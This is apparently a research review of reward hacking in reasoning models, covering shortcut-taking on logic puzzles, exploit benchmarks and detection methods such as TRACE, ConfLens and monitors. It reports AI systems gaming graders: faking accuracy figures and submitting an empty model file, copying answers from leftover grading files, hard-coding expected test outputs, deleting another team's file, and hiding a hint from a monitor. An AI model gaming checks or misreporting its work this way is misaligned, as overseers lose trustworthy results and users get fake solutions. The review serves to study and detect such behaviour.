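The most severe breakdown occurred with a reward written by a language model. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had Kimi K2 propose 50 reward functions. They added each one to three basic rewards for format and correctness, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps. They ranked the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong and unreadable answers.

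Training with the basic rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. One proposed reward added 5 points for a right answer with at most 30 words of thinking, and smaller bonuses for right answers with more. The model trained with it had an F1 of 0.059. It wrote almost nothing in its thinking section, then gave a wrong number on 1,270 of 1,319 questions. As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues combined five of the 50 rewards chosen at random, which happened to include this one. The F1 fell to 0.047, with 2.4% of questions answered correctly.

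Ahmadi and colleagues blame large incentives that don't depend on correctness, but by their own description this bonus went only to right answers. The basic rewards give 3 points for an exact answer and subtract 1.5 for one that is far off, so a model that is right 3% of the time would average about −1.2, even with the bonus. The model trained on the basic rewards alone was right 43.8% of the time and would score considerably higher. Unless many of the collapsed model's wrong answers were near misses, which get partial credit, it was scoring badly on the reward it was trained on. That looks more like failed training than reward hacking. With only four answers per question, a few short answers that happened to be right could have pushed the model into a state where it was right too rarely to learn to do better.

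Another of the 50 rewards led to a clearer case of hacking. It gave 3 points if the thinking was 100 to 400 characters long and subtracted 1 point if it was not, whether or not the answer was right. A badly wrong answer with thinking in that range therefore earned 1.5 points in total, nearly as much as the 2 points for a right answer with thinking outside it. The model trained with this reward had an F1 of 0.172.

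### The model that wrote nine tokens

Reasoning can also disappear when the reward has no length term. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and using the expected markers added up to 1 point.

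Late in the run, at around 23,000 steps, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped. The length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The long responses were probably hitting the 3,600-token limit before reaching an answer, so giving only a prediction would have been the safest response.

Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, but there is a good argument that the model had learned, correctly, that reasoning didn't help. It earned most of its reward by predicting the right idea, and nine tokens are enough for that. When they fine-tuned the same base model to output only the label, it was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, while the models they trained by reinforcement learning to reason first scored between 69% and 73%. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the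 effect of reasoning, but it gives no sign that leaving out the reasoning lowers accuracy on this task.

Results on unfamiliar material give reasoning slightly more support. On ideas from outside language processing, the two best reasoning models scored 48% and 49%, against 46% for the label-only model. But the 49% model's reasoning had often shrunk to superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent when the question contained no dates, so it's hard to attribute its lead to the quality of its reasoning.

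The nine tokens count as hacking under the looser definition, because the model collected the points for the thinking marker without doing any thinking, and the designers wanted an explanation that people could read. The model did earn the points for correct predictions legitimately. The short model is the better product for someone who needs only the forecast.

Penalising responses shorter than 600 characters didn't bring the reasoning back. Mule and colleagues found that the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Fine-tuning the model first on a small set of explanations worked better. One such set had only 170 idea pairs, with explanations taken from the papers themselves. After this fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning algorithm produced coherent reasoning throughout, with an accuracy of 71.4%.

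## Gaming the answer check, and whether longer reasoning makes it worse

A model can game the answer check even when the reward has no mode bonus or length term. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how much a single score leaves out, including whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound.

Researchers often link this gaming to long reasoning, but they can mean four different things by this. Training a model with an outcome reward to reason at length may teach it to game the check used in training. The trained model may then game tasks it has never seen. A given model may game more when it reasons longer. And models may game more on harder tasks, where they also reason longest.

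Reports from 2025 showed that leading models gamed answer checks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI researchers found o3-mini gaming coding tasks without being prompted to. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, detected gaming in 30% of the runs by OpenAI's o3 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution. None of these reports included a comparison that could isolate the effect of reasoning.

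### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies gaming with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, gives each train's direction, and asks for the shortest rule that explains which trains go east. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead repeat the directions it was given, answering that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

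The usual check applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the directions, so both answers pass. But the list is useless for a third train. Answering with a list also isn't a reasonable reading of the task, since the prompt asks for a pattern in the trains' attributes.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and run the check again. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names, but the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it mentions only train0 and train1, which no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

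The renaming test needs only the finished answer, so it works on commercial models that hide their reasoning. It also catches answers that are phrased as rules but only list specific cases. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has the car named car0_1, or another named car, and so on up to car10_1. The test suits tasks in which the names carry no meaning, but a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number has nothing comparable to rename.

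Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles once. The table shows a selection of the results, with averages calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 9,400 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 13,100 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.0% | 368 | 6,200 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 | 14,600 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 45.0% | 0 | 16,000 |
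| Olmo-3 7B | 11.5% | 0 | 17,800 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 47.0% | 0 | 2,700 |
| GPT-4.5 | 41.3% | 0 | 400 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 0 | 300 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic answer check. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced none, which supports this conclusion because they failed most of the harder puzzles and could easily have listed the trains instead. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues partly had to presume which of them were trained this way. GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. Two of the Olmo models, whose training is public and used such a check, produced none.

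Olmo-3.1 had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 32B but more of it, and it took 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that continued training leads models to take shortcuts. That is plausible, although 13 in 1,000 is limited evidence.

### Same model, different check

The best evidence that training can teach gaming comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues changed only the answer check. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which already wrote long chains of thought, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed version, with a maximum reward of 10.

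In the copy trained with the original check, the scores under both checks rose together for about 250 steps. Then the score under the original check kept rising while the score under the renamed check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Both copies reasoned at length, but only the one trained with the weak check learned to list the trains, so the weak check was enough to produce gaming and long reasoning alone was not. Training taught each copy to give whatever its check would accept, which doesn't support the broader claim that training a model to reason teaches it to cheat. The result comes from one run per check, with one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The gaming also started late, so a brief test of a new reward could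 miss it. In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, reasoning under the no-thinking label was similarly rare after 100 steps and nearly universal after 500.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found gaming in coding tasks. All four models learned it during reinforcement learning, with the help of information the researchers had given them about the testing environment, either in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training. Telling the models not to exploit it delayed the gaming and made it less common but didn't prevent it.

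A model also has to be capable enough to find a weakness in the check. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended training with a hack rate of 8%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 48%. Many of the adaptive methods described earlier used 1.5-billion-parameter models, so the absence of obvious cheating in those experiments may be weak evidence that larger models would not cheat.

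A length term could make a weak check more dangerous, because a shortcut is often quicker to write than a genuine solution. Suppose all eight answers to a train puzzle pass the weak check, but seven are genuine rules, each found after 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and one is a list written after 200. With a length term and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the list would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as any lone short answer among correct ones. An occasional shortcut would then be the most strongly reinforced answer in the group. This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result, and the effect would be weaker if the model reasoned for a long time before falling back on a list.

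### Gaming tasks that were not part of training

A model that learns to game one check in training may not game others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether gaming generalizes in this way, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
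|---|---|
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, although one test expects a wrong output |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Offering the feedback link less often to hostile customers |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different assistant |
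| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader reportedly prefers |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

They compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of Olmo-3-32B-Think. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% (2.7 times the earlier model's rate). Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the three programming and data-entry settings and by 43% in the other five.

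Part of the increase in gaming in the programming settings probably reflects skill. These settings record gaming only if the code passes every test, including the correct ones, so a model that programs poorly gets a low rate however inclined it is to cheat. Suppose two models both special-case the faulty test half the time, but one passes the remaining tests on 20% of problems and the other on 80%. Their recorded rates would be 10% and 40%, even though they are equally inclined to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the data-entry setting, where the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat.

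The 43% rise in the other settings is much smaller, but it is less open to this objection because choosing an answer or leaving out a link takes little skill. The earlier and later models also differed in more than reinforcement learning on reasoning. Some of the later models learned from reward models on a broader range of tasks, and the Olmo pair differed by a stage of preference training. Olmo showed the smallest increase, possibly because the earlier model had already picked up habits from the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 during training.

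A second comparison is harder to explain by skill. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks with files and a command line, then searched the logs for exploits. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, although they completed nearly the same share of tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%. Both models have the same architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then gave V3 mainly supervised training, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's lack of a supervised stage could explain part of the gap, since supervised training may teach a model to do what users expect.

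In one of its exploits, R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine-learning model in five steps. It read the script that would check its submission and worked out that the script never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures, saved an empty file in place of the model, and passed. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

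Gaming learned in training can persist in a finished product. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of special-casing tests at least partly to training that had rewarded it. It is unknown how much gaming on unfamiliar tasks comes from such rewarded exploits and how much comes from the style of reasoning that training encourages, such as thinking about how a grader will score an answer.

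Models can also learn to game the check without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Some agents were shown a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 70% of them cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents shown an empty record. A high rate of gaming in a group of agents may therefore reflect what they have seen as much as how their developers trained them.

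*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", citing low base rates and a lack of confirmation under natural conditions. The rating is based on two studies and covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out most of the evidence above. The objection about artificial conditions still applies to some of that evidence. Telling a model which wrong answer will score highest is artificial, and a model that gives that answer may simply think it is following instructions.

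### More effort from the same model

The train puzzles give the clearest case of a model gaming the answer check more when it reasons for longer. Helff and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the same 1,000 puzzles at three effort settings. In the text, they report 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts as effort increases, but their detailed results for high effort add up to 83.

| Effort | Tokens per puzzle | Solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of puzzles not genuinely solved |
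|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 54.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 67.8% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 13,100 | 79.5% | 83 | 40% |

Between low and high effort, the model found genuine rules for about 250 more puzzles and also took 83 shortcuts. The weak check would have accepted all of these, and about 9% of the answers that passed it at high effort would have been lists rather than rules.

The last column shows that effort changes what the model does when it can't find a rule. At low effort, it gave a wrong answer but never listed the trains. At high effort, it listed them in about two of every five such cases. The puzzles left unsolved at high effort are harder on average, but that can't explain the increase, because the model never took this shortcut on the same puzzles at low effort. A likely reason is that a model with more tokens can test its candidate rules against the trains, notice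 that they all fail, and look for something that passes.

This pattern doesn't hold across models. Olmo-3 7B wrote the longest responses in the study and took no shortcuts, while GPT-5-nano wrote about a third as much and took 368. Reasoning length is a poor guide to whether a model games the answer check, except when comparing the same model at different settings.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weaker effect in their eight settings. They compared low and high effort in six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high meant 16,000. Overall, all six models gamed more at high effort. If effort made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 64 times. But for three of the six, the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced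 gaming. In the sales setting, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more invalid sales at high effort, while the Claude models recorded fewer.

The researchers also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 with no reasoning. Each model gamed the answer check at least as often without reasoning as it did at any reasoning level. So turning reasoning off can't be relied on to prevent gaming, and a little reasoning seems to have reduced it in these two models.

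The two studies may disagree because their shortcuts differ. In most of the eight settings, the model can see the undesirable option from the start, so it can pick the answer the grader rewards without a long search, and extra reasoning gives it a chance to reconsider. In the train puzzles, the model can fall back on the list after failing to find a rule. If this explanation is right, extra reasoning should increase gaming mainly where the shortcut takes work to find or where the model turns to it only after trying to solve the task honestly. Neither study tested this directly.

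### Harder tasks

The evidence on difficulty is more consistent. In the train puzzles, about 92% of shortcuts came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. But harder puzzles differ from easier ones in many ways, so the best tests change a task's difficulty without changing the shortcut.

Roth and colleagues did this with Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. They gave each model access to files in which they had hidden the solution and the game's source code, which contained a deliberate bug. They made each game harder in five steps, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the tower, or shuffling the tiles more. Five models played ten games at each level. For most models and games, the share of games in which the model hacked rose at every step.

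Harder games often last longer, which could give a model more time to stumble on the files. The Wordle result is evidence against this explanation, because harder versions of Wordle allow fewer guesses. A bigger concern is that opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around, and the prompts did not always forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues argue that the behaviour is usually deliberate, since models that hack once nearly always do it again and sometimes explicitly reject the honest route in their reasoning.

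Thaman's benchmark has a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard version has up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional hidden checks, but the available exploits are the same. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate in the hard version.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
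|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

According to Thaman, a shortcut becomes attractive when it takes much less work than the honest solution. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. An o3 run noticed a file left over from the grading system, copied the answers from it and finished in two calls. The shortcut saves more work as the log grows, because only the honest search gets longer.

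The small differences in these rates deserve little weight. The paper describes about 275 scored runs per model, or roughly 69 for each of the four task families, so a single exploit would be about 1.4% of a family's runs. Yet it reports rates as low as 0.3% for one family. Either there were more runs than the paper describes or the rates are not simple shares of runs.

The benchmark also measures chain length, which is the number of linked steps in a task rather than the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. In a three-step chain, for example, the agent finds an unusual period in a log, extracts the records from that period and joins them to other data. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off.

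A longer chain has more places to cheat, so some increase is expected. If every step had a 2% chance of an exploit, a five-step chain would contain at least one about 10% of the time. But this would produce a steady rise rather than a jump. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer confirm its own result. The jump therefore seems to depend on what the agent can verify, and it provides no evidence about longer chains of thought.

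Harder tasks don't always produce more cheating, because a model also needs a shortcut that is easy to notice and use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for a task whose training and test data shared entities, but only 16.3% for one whose data contained no signal to learn, which should have had the highest rate if only difficulty mattered.

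### Guessing on science problems

Models can take shortcuts without hidden files or faulty tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited written solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for guesses and searches that replaced the derivation a problem was meant to test. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. The answer was right, but the model used none of the number theory that the problem was supposed to require.

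A panel of three language models flagged such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The two harder groups included solutions from weaker models than the textbook group did. With only the strongest current model from each family, the share still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

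On 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their shortcut rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but with these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut. The panel flagged almost nothing on textbook problems, so its false alarm rate must vary with the material. If it wrongly flags more solutions when the problems are hard to follow, its errors explain part of the measured rise in shortcuts with difficulty.

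The audit also casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning training increases gaming. The panel flagged 60.4% of solutions from GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and 12.3% of those from Kimi K3, which does. Across the 11 models, the less accurate ones generally took more shortcuts. Strong models guess less often because they can solve more problems, so training reduces the occasions for cheating, whatever its effect on a model's tendency to cheat.

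Difficulty also does not fully explain which problems models guess on. The panel flagged 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a very hard set of physics problems, and 42% of solutions to the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam. Answers to PHYBench are usually formulas, which Ren and colleagues suggest are harder to guess and test than whole numbers. This matters for training because the problems whose answers are easiest for a program to check may also be the easiest to guess.

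When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline, the strictest version of the instruction lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems solved with a sound derivation fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost correct answers had therefore lacked adequate support, but the instruction also made the models miss some problems that they could have solved properly.

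Hard tasks lead to both longer reasoning and more gaming, so the two tend to appear together even if neither causes the other. An adaptive model uses thinking mode for its hardest questions, so most gamed answers could come from that mode even if thinking doesn't cause gaming. Developers could separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty by running the same questions in both modes, as Helff and colleagues did with effort settings.

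### How often current models game

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer current, so their rates are weak evidence about the latest ones. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. News coverage of the launch, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for both Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

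| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training such models, so the very wide range suggests that developers' other choices matter a great deal. The tracker's definition of cheating is broader than gaming an answer check. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

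Other tests, of slightly older models, were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text without leaving the permitted area. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models may not differ. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, according to the trade publication Forkast, detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated.

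GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is far lower than these figures, but the tests are too different to show whether it is an improvement. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 programming tasks and concluded that earlier reward-hacking problems in Claude models had been resolved. But Ren and colleagues' panel flagged shortcuts in 38.2% of the same model's science solutions, nearly twice the rate for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited bugs in the source code in 28% of its trials.

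Developers and evaluators have some control over these rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. When Thaman repaired the check by removing access to leftover grading files, protecting the scoring scripts and verifying each step, the average exploit rate across the 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

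## Telling an efficient answer from a shortcut

A model that answers in 200 tokens may have skipped reasoning it didn't need, or it may have found a way past the answer check. Training for brevity rewards both, which suggests an argument that such training favours cheating:

1. Once a model knows a shortcut, using it takes fewer tokens than solving the problem.
2. The reward that trains the router pays for fewer tokens.
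3. The answer check can't tell the shortcut from a solution.
4. So wherever a shortcut exists, the reward prefers it.

The conclusion follows if "prefers" only means that the shortcut scores higher. But the model won't necessarily learn to cheat, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the model produces. Each premise also has exceptions.

### What a brevity reward adds to a weak check

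A weak answer check can reward cheating even without a length term, so the argument matters only where brevity changes the result. The table uses the length term that Lee and colleagues tested, which subtracts 0.3 for every 8,192 tokens. The shortcut is a hypothetical one that takes 200 tokens and always passes the check.

| Question | Best honest answer | Outcome reward only: honest / shortcut | With length term: honest / shortcut |
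|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 tokens, always right | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Solvable at length | 8,000 tokens, always right | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.99 |
| Mostly too hard | 8,000 tokens, right 10% of the time | 0.10 / 1.00 | −0.19 / 0.99 |

The length term matters most for questions that the model can solve reliably but only with long reasoning. An outcome reward alone gives the model no reason to cheat on these questions, but the length term does, because the shortcut is shorter. The length term matters less on the easy question, where the shortcut saves almost nothing, and on the hardest question, where cheating already earns much more reward under the weak check.

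A mode bonus is less closely tied to cheating, because a model can collect it by reasoning after the marker that ends the thinking section, as in the audit by Gan and colleagues, and still solve the problem honestly. Zhang and colleagues designed AdaptThink to favour no-thinking mode only as long as accuracy holds up, but the answer check measures that accuracy, so a shortcut that passes the check does not register as a drop in accuracy.

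Whether a check can tell a shortcut from a solution depends on the task. Renaming the trains exposes a model that merely listed them, but a program that checks only the final number of a mathematics problem has no similar test. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this is why models guess on science problems. They reason that when only the final answer is rewarded, guessing and testing always beats giving up, and a derivation earns no more than a successful search. They propose a training experiment to test the conjecture.

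### Finding a shortcut and using one

Shortcuts take little reasoning to use, but finding one often takes a lot. In the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini listed the trains only at higher effort, probably after failing to find a rule. During training, a model needs this long search mainly while the shortcut is new. Each success makes the model more likely to use the shortcut again, and eventually it may do so without searching.

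The rise in gaming with effort is consistent with the argument about brevity. The effort experiments measure how often a trained model takes a shortcut within one response, while the argument is about what happens to a shortcut in training once the model has found it. But a brevity reward also discourages long searches, so it could keep a model from discovering shortcuts that take a lot of reasoning to find.

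In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested how the difficulty of a shortcut affects training. They put the correct answer in the prompt of each mathematics problem, either directly or as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. When the answer was given directly, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the calculation made training take longer, but the model ended up near the maximum with every version. There was no reward for brevity, so the experiment can't show whether one would have delayed or prevented the model's discovery of the harder shortcuts.

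A model may write a long response even when it uses a familiar shortcut. In one experiment, the answer check accepted any negative number, and one model reasoned its way to 22 and then submitted −22. In training with answers hidden in the prompt, reasoning length changed in much the same way whether or not the model was cheating. The outcome reward gave the model no reason to drop the unnecessary text, but adding a length term to the reward would.

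A 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answer check accepted any program containing the word "else" learned to write code without reasoning. The 600-token limit on responses may have encouraged this.

### TRACE: how early is the reward secured?

TRACE, a detection method from Wang, Joshi and colleagues, measures how much of a model's reasoning it didn't need in order to pass. The method cuts a finished chain of thought at several points, closes the reasoning section there and forces an answer. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and records the share that pass the answer check. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these shares, so it is high if the model could have passed early.

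In this invented example, the columns show how much of the reasoning TRACE keeps:

| Response | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hard question | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut, hard question | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Honest, easy question | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

For the shortcut, the first interval contributes 0.2 × (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.18 and the other four contribute 0.2 each, for a total of 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

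The researchers planted four loopholes:

| Task | In the prompt | In the answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | A correct solution appears, with an instruction not to use it and to admit it if used | Any program containing "else" passes |

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and a Llama model, trained on about 24,000 mathematics problems and about 900 programming problems. Each cheating model was trained until it earned more reward than a counterpart trained without the loophole. Individual responses were labelled by swapping the hint for a wrong one, or removing the loophole from the check, and seeing whether the model still passed.

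The comparison method was a monitor, a larger language model (72 billion parameters for mathematics, 32 billion for programming) that reads the chain of thought and judges whether it is genuine. Detection is measured by F1, which combines the share of cheating responses that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in every prompt, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a hint, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

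One response shows why the monitor struggled. The problem concerns a horse that moves like a chess knight, earns two carrots each time it lands on a black square and pays one carrot per move. The hidden hint was the correct answer, 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then wrote that the horse would always pay more than it earned, and answered 0. Its explanation contradicts its own calculation, but it never mentions the hint. (The profit really is zero because a knight lands on black every other move, so its two carrots pay for two moves.)

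TRACE can also help find loopholes nobody suspected. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem numbers as the giveaway. Grouping the responses by the monitor's verdicts did not reveal this.

TRACE requires many forced answers and access to the answer check. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConfLens, which requires less computation. At the end of each reasoning step, ConfLens forces the model to begin an answer and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few possible first tokens. It treats early concentration as a sign of a shortcut, whether or not the answer would pass the check. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the monitor.

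| Task and loophole | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, "a Stanford professor thinks" hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, answer as problem number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, multiples of 5 pass | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, "a Stanford professor thinks" hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, solution at start of prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
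| Code, answers containing "2" pass | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

If half the responses in a test are shortcuts, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67. By that standard, none of the methods did well on code with the professor's hint. TRACE and ConfLens worked much better on mathematics when the model had learned to use the loophole in training. ConfLens took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, and TRACE took 3.82.

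Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested reward models, which score whole responses and are common in training for open-ended tasks. Among the responses these models accepted, the share with correct answers exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and about 7 in code. A reward model may therefore accept a shortcut even when it scores the reasoning along with the answer. Adding a warning from ConfLens to suspicious responses made the reward models favour faithful ones more often.

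### Honest answers that look like cheating

In the worked example, the honest answer to the easy question has the same TRACE score as the shortcut. This is a serious problem for adaptive models, which are supposed to recognise questions they can answer early.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured early commitment in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b without planting any loopholes. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning, and compared it with a monitor given only the text. Their measure is the average difference between the rates at which the two methods' accuracy improves. A value near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model settles on it.

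For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU question set, and 0.012 on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond. The model often had the answer to an MMLU question almost immediately but kept writing. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. A detector that flags early commitment as suspicious would catch many of the answers on which an adaptive model should save tokens.

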